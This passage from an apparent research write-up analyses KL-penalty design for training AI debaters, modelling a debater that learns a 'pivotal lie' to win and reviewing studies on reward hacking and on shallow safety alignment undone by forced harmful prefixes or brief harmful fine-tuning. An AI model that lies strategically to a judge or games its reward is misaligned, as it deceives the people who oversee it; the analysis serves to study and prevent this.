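A few studies measure where in a text fine-tuned language models differ from the models they started as. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers to harmful requests. The KL divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

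The explanation resembles the one for the pivotal lie, except that the changed tokens lead to a refusal instead of a deception. Safety training teaches the model to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot". The base model, which serves as the reference, already tends to continue such a phrase with a refusal, so changing a few tokens is enough. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% without any safety training.

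It also leaves the model fragile. The chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers forced them to start with more tokens of a harmful answer. A model that always refuses in training almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training hardly corrects its behavior there. In a debate, Alice could similarly learn to open honestly but, if an unlucky sample started her on a false claim, still defend it just as the reference would.

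Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on harmful examples also changed the early tokens most. After six steps on 100 such examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88%.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers another explanation, based on gradients. Once a text is consistent with itself, the probabilities of later tokens respond only weakly to changes in the model's parameters, so training mainly alters the beginning. If that is right, training would concentrate its changes early even where the optimal penalized policy puts them elsewhere. The observed early concentration fits the pivotal-lie calculation but is weak evidence for it.

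*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, is closer to debate training because it studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two trained versions on competition mathematics. One version, trained without a KL penalty, had almost the same next-token distribution as the base model at over 83% of token positions. For the other version, the figure was over 98%. Differences were largest at the start of an answer, small in the middle and slightly larger again at the end, where formatting changed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions across the whole answer.

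The team then let the base model write and occasionally substituted the trained model's choice where the two disagreed. For the more conservatively trained version, about 38 substitutions per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Reversing about 29 of the trained model's choices undid the gain. The substitutions were few, and most were already among the base model's top three options, so they added few nats of KL. If training changed a debater in a similar way, a learned lie would be hard to spot in an average over tokens. But the useful substitutions were spread throughout the answer, which fits a series of small decisions better than one decisive opening.

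None of these studies trained debaters, and a token's position within one answer isn't the same as its position in a debate. Alice begins a new message every turn, so changes concentrated in early tokens could appear at the start of each message and be little help in identifying which turn contains the lie.

How far into a response the changes reach also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 as the standard method did. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a high KL divergence throughout answers to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts a response as the model produces it and spreads the KL fairly evenly, ending at roughly 5 nats at an early and a middle position and nearly 8 at a late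 one. All three aim to make models refuse harmful requests, so a developer knows which behaviour should persist. A debate trainer would first have to decide which later turns should change, and in which direction.

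## Weighting turns by depth and capping the KL of each turn

The transcript-level penalty weights each nat of KL divergence equally in every turn, so the policy departs from the reference mostly in the turns where doing so gains the most reward per nat. A developer who wants the departures in other turns can weight the penalty differently from turn to turn, or cap the KL divergence of each turn.

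### Weights that grow towards the opening

Two of the game solvers' regularizers compared earlier already set unequal prices, for reasons that have nothing to do with honesty. Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2017), in *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games*, gave each information set *h* the weight

β(*h*) = 2 + Σ 2^*r* ( M_*r*(*h*) − 1 ), summed over *r* from 1 to *d*,

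where *d* is the largest number of turns Alice can still have after *h*, and M_*r*(*h*) is the largest number of decisions that one plan can cover from *h* through her next *r* turns. Their proof of strong convexity works upwards from the last decisions, and each earlier weight has to cancel the negative terms that the later ones leave behind, so the weights build up towards the opening.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2021), in *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*, arrived at a similar shape by another route with the dilatable global entropy. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, write out its definition. Let *q*(*ha*) be the probability of the sequence that ends with action *a* at *h*. The global entropy is

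The weighted sum is Σ *w*(*ha*) *q*(*ha*) ln *q*(*ha*), where *w*(*ha*) = γ(*h*) − Σ γ(*h′*) and γ(*h*) is 1 plus the largest value of Σ γ(*h′*) over the actions at *h*.

In both formulas, *h′* runs over the information sets that may follow the action. So γ(*h*) is the largest number of decisions that one plan can cover from *h* onwards.

Nothing in this definition divides by the probability of an earlier sequence, so it doesn't look like a dilated entropy. To see that it is one, start from a dilated entropy with weights γ(*h*) and split the logarithm:

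Σ γ(*h*) Σ *q*(*ha*) ln( *q*(*ha*)/*x*(*h*) ) = Σ γ(*h*) Σ *q*(*ha*) ln *q*(*ha*) − Σ γ(*h*) *x*(*h*) ln *x*(*h*).

Own reach *x*(*h*) is the probability of the sequence leading to *h*, so each *q*(*ha*) ln *q*(*ha*) appears once with the coefficient γ(*h*) and once with the coefficient −γ(*h′*) for every *h′* that may follow. These coefficients sum to *w*(*ha*). At the opening, own reach is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the opening adds no extra term. As Farina and colleagues point out, the two functions agree only on valid strategies, because the split relies on the *q*(*ha*) at *h* summing to *x*(*h*).

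If Alice speaks six times and Bob's replies are predictable, the weights are:

| Alice's turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroer and colleagues | 260 | 100 | 36 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Global entropy | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### Keeping the weights in the objective

These weights change the equilibrium when used in a fixed penalty, unlike when used in a solver's steps. The temperature at each decision becomes τ times the weight, so the penalty is larger for early departures than for late ones.

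Suppose a lie in any one of Alice's six turns raises her chance of winning by 0.3, and further lies add nothing. The reference policy lies 1% of the time in each turn, and τ is 0.05. The table shows how often she tells her first lie in each turn, calculated by working backwards from the last turn.

| Turn of the first lie | Equal weights | Weights 6 to 1 | Weights 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.9% | 65% |
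| 2 | 16% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 16% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 16% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 16% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 16% | 66% | 0.7% |
| Any turn | 96% | 84% | 75% |

The global entropy's weights leave the penalty on the last turn unchanged and raise it on all the others. The total rate of lying falls a little, but last-turn lies become four times as common, and if Alice has the last word, Bob can't answer them. A developer borrowing a solver's regularizer would probably prefer weights that rise towards the end, which move most of the lying to the opening and leave Bob the whole debate to expose it. The developer can use such weights because any positive weights keep the penalty convex.

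When Bob has a choice of replies, a plan-level penalty with weights γ(*h*) has an effective temperature of τγ(*h*)/*y*(*h*), where *y*(*h*) is the opponent reach. In the earlier debate with five turns and two replies between turns, γ falls from 31 at the opening to 1 at the end. If Bob's two replies are always equally likely, *y* also falls, from 1 to 1/16, and the effective temperatures are 31, 30, 28, 24 and 16 times τ. With equal weights they would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times τ. So the global entropy largely removes the freeze on late turns, and a smaller τ could loosen all five turns together.

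That balance requires equally likely replies, and sentences are far from equally likely. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 messages of 200 tokens, and γ at the opening counts all of them, but the messages Bob writes have probabilities nearer 10^−87 than 10^−1000. The opening would then freeze even harder than the replies. A developer who wants depth weights for a language model should attach them to the turn number and use the transcript-level penalty.

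### Penalizing visited states

A different idea, penalizing the situations a policy ends up in, also gives the weights 6 to 1. In reinforcement learning, the occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution over the states it visits. In a debate, the obvious state is the transcript so far.

Cut every transcript off after Alice's ℓ-th message, and let P_ℓ be the distribution over the results. Let D_*s* be the average KL divergence at her *s*-th decision, meaning the sum of *x*(*h*)*y*(*h*) KL(π‖ρ) over the information sets where she makes it. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of P_ℓ from its reference version is D_1 + … + D_ℓ. Adding this up over all lengths from 1 to *T* gives

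Σ_ℓ ( D_1 + … + D_ℓ ) = Σ_*s* ( *T* − *s* + 1 ) D_*s*.

Decision *s* belongs to the *T* − *s* + 1 prefixes of length *s* or more, so a sum over prefixes counts it that many times. The resulting penalty is exactly the global entropy with a reference policy added when Bob is predictable. When he isn't, it keeps the opponent reach *y* and avoids counting his possible wordings.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves the discounted version, in which the state is the text so far and the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the KL divergences at each token, with later tokens discounted. The lemma assumes that nothing in the environment is random and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. A random Bob violates the first assumption, but the result still holds because his probabilities cancel from the ratio, as they did for whole transcripts.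 On transcripts, then, a visited-state KL penalty is the usual per-token penalty with more weight on early tokens.

A penalty on the distribution of states at each turn differs from a penalty on transcript prefixes when several paths lead to the same state. Suppose the state records only whether Alice currently stands by a false claim. She makes the claim in her opening 10% of the time and the reference does so 1% of the time, which gives a KL of 0.14 nats. If both always withdraw the claim in the second turn, their states are identical from then on, and the state penalty over six turns totals 0.14 nats. If both always defend it, the difference persists and the total is 0.87 nats. The prefix penalty totals 0.87 nats in both cases, because the false opening stays in the transcript after Alice withdraws it.

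A coarser state could also leave out style, which can otherwise use up more KL than a lie does. But someone has to decide what the state records, and two arguments that share a state are penalized equally even if one of them is dishonest.

### Evidence from other environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking, where a policy earns a high measured reward while doing badly at the intended task. They compared penalties on actions with penalties on visited states in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. In each environment, they trained the policy on a flawed reward and scored it on a better one, which for the language model came from a larger reward model.

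Insulin dosing shows why the states a policy visits can matter. The flawed reward counts the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Each dose is close to what the reference policy would give, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities because they have no formula that one can evaluate directly. The team therefore trained a second network to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the log ratio. They also tried the χ² divergence in place of KL. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

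| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Actions, KL | Visited, KL | Actions, χ² | Visited, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 | same as actions |

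"Visited" here refers to pairs of a state and an action. This form of the penalty beat the action penalty in all four environments where the two could differ, by a wide margin for insulin and a narrow one for traffic. Penalizing states alone was less reliable. It gave the best result for the pandemic, but with χ² it barely improved on the reference in traffic. The team also picked each coefficient using the true reward, which someone training debaters doesn't have.

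Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once developers train language models over many turns or with tools. By the sum above, the two KL penalties differ only in the heavier weight on early turns, as long as the state is the full transcript. They could differ more with a coarser state, or with χ² in place of KL, because χ² doesn't split into a sum over decisions.

They also prove that no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, the reference policy leaves a good state with a small probability at each step and never returns, and the new policy doubles that probability. Doubling a 1% chance adds only 0.004 nats of KL per step, but over a long run it raises the share of time in the bad state from a half to nearly two thirds. The policy receives the flawed reward at every step it spends there. The pivotal falsehood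 is similar in that Alice departs from the reference once and benefits for the rest of the debate. But a debate gives its reward only once, at the verdict, so the gain can't grow with the debate's length and the counterexample doesn't apply directly.

### The price of a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee for a penalty based on the χ² divergence between the states and actions a policy visits and those the reference policy visits. Let *r* be the correlation between the measured and true rewards under the reference policy, and σ the standard deviation of the measured reward under that policy. The penalized reward is the measured reward minus σ√(1 − *r*²) times the square root of the χ² divergence. If a policy's penalized reward is higher than the reference policy's, its true reward is higher too.

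In a debate, the measured reward is the judge's verdict. Suppose verdicts correlate with correctness at 0.8 when the honest reference plays, and Alice wins half the time. Then σ is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.3. At a single decision with two options, the square root of χ² is |*p* − ρ| / √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is an option's old probability and *p* is its new one. The penalty is therefore proportional to the change in probability. For a lie that the reference tells 1% of the time, the penalty is 3 per unit of added probability, while the gain is at most 1 per unit, so Alice never lies more than the reference does. A KL penalty can't match this at ordinary temperatures, because its penalty per unit grows only logarithmically as the lie gets rarer.

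The same coefficient stops nearly everything else. A true argument that the reference policy uses 10% of the time incurs a penalty of 1, and one it uses half the time incurs 0.6. Few arguments are worth even the smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some environments no policy satisfies the guarantee's condition, even where better policies exist. In their experiments, they tried χ² coefficients from σ down to a hundredth of σ, or less for the language model, and the table above reports the best of them.

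### When no coefficient works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether a workable coefficient exists at all. In four gridworlds they took a safe policy as the reference, one policy trained on the true reward and one that had learned to hack the measured reward. They then checked whether any coefficient would rank the second policy above the other two. The coefficient has to be large enough to cancel the hacking policy's extra reward and small enough to leave the intended improvement worthwhile:

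( J_hack − J_true ) / ( D_hack − D_true ) < τ < ( J_true − J_ref ) / D_true.

Here J is the measured reward and D the divergence from the reference, and the hacking policy is the more distant of the two.

They repeated the test with ten random seeds per gridworld, two divergences (KL and the square root of χ²) and two methods of turning learned values into action probabilities. In nine of the 16 combinations of gridworld, divergence and method, no seed had a workable coefficient. In one gridworld, every seed had a workable coefficient under the first method, but only 40% to 50% of seeds did under the second.

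This is a check on fixed policies, and training might find a useful policy somewhere between the three. The team was also comparing the penalty with its own method. In the tomato gridworld, where at most 30% of seeds passed, Laidlaw and colleagues' trained policies had clearly improved on their reference. The inequality is still worth applying to a debate because it holds for any penalty with a single coefficient. Suppose a strong honest line gains 0.2 over the reference's usual play and has a KL of 4 nats from the reference, while the pivotal falsehood gains 0.4 and has a KL of 5.1. The honest line beats the lie only if τ is above 0.18, and beats the usual play only if τ is below 0.05, so no τ works. If the honest line's KL were only 2 nats, any τ between 0.065 and 0.1 would work. A reference that already argues well therefore widens the range of usable temperatures.

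### A cap on each turn

Under a KL penalty, however a developer weights it, Alice can still depart far from the reference policy when the payoff is large enough. A cap limits her departure regardless of the payoff. Suppose a developer allows a total of 0.6 nats over six turns. If only the total is capped, Alice can use it all on one pivotal turn, and if the reference lies there 1% of the time, she can lie 25% of the time. If each turn is capped at 0.1 nats, she can lie on that turn about 8% of the time.

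The gap is wider with a larger KL allowance. The debater who told the pivotal falsehood 95% of the time diverged from the reference by 4.7 nats in total. If those 4.7 nats were split into equal caps on the six turns, the debater could open with the falsehood at most 30% of the time. The caps would hardly affect the five later turns, in which the debater defends the claim, because the reference already defends it 90% of the time.

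Per-turn caps help much less when the lie can come in any turn. Suppose a lie would be rewarded in any of the six turns and has a 1% chance under the reference in each one. A limit of 0.6 nats on the whole debate allows at least one lie in 44% of debates, and capping each turn at 0.1 nats only reduces that to 40%.

Capping each turn's KL at *c* also keeps the set of allowed strategies convex. Multiplying both sides of the limit by the player's own reach gives *x*(*h*) KL(π‖ρ) ≤ *c* *x*(*h*), and in sequence form the left side is convex and the right side is linear. The payoffs contain no penalties, so the debate stays zero-sum and has an equilibrium, although it may have more than one. A limit on the total transcript-level KL is harder to work with, because how much of it Alice uses also depends on Bob.

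### What a cap also blocks

Within a capped decision, the best policy is still the reference reweighted by exp(Q/τ), but τ now takes whatever value makes the KL divergence equal the cap. With two options, the resulting probabilities don't depend on the size of the gain. The policy tells a lie with 8% probability whether the lie raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.01 or by 0.4, whereas a fixed temperature of 0.05 would give the lie with the smaller gain a probability of only 1.2%. A developer can avoid this by using a penalty and a cap together.

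The cap also limits true arguments. If the reference finds a decisive refutation 1% of the time, Bob can use it only 8% of the time under a cap of 0.1 nats, however much it would gain him. With a fixed temperature of 0.05 instead of a cap, and a gain of 0.8, he would use it almost always. Under the cap, Alice's false opening would usually go unrefuted, even though the cap was meant to limit such lies. The developer could give Bob a looser cap than Alice, or rebuttals a looser cap than openings, but would need to know in advance where honest argument has to differ most from the reference.

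The KL cap has to apply after every transcript separately. Tracking each turn's average KL across many debates, and raising the temperature when the average exceeds the cap, works for the opening because it has only one information set. But if a particular challenge comes up in 1% of debates, Alice can lie in turn five every time it does, at 4.6 nats, and add only 0.046 nats to that turn's average.

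Finally, a turn is only one possible unit for the cap. Suppose each message has 300 tokens in 15 sentences, its total KL is capped at 0.1 nats, and the lie depends on a single word that has a 1% probability under the reference policy.

| Unit of the cap | Allowance per unit | Highest rate of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.1 nats | 8% |
| Sentence | 0.0067 nats | 2.3% |
| Token | 0.00033 nats | 1.3% |

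Smaller units make it harder to lie in one word, but they make it equally hard to correct a claim in one word, such as by changing "is" to "is not". Raising the token allowance back to 0.1 nats would restore the 8%, but a 300-token message could then move 30 nats from the reference, which would let Alice write almost anything as long as no single word was surprising.
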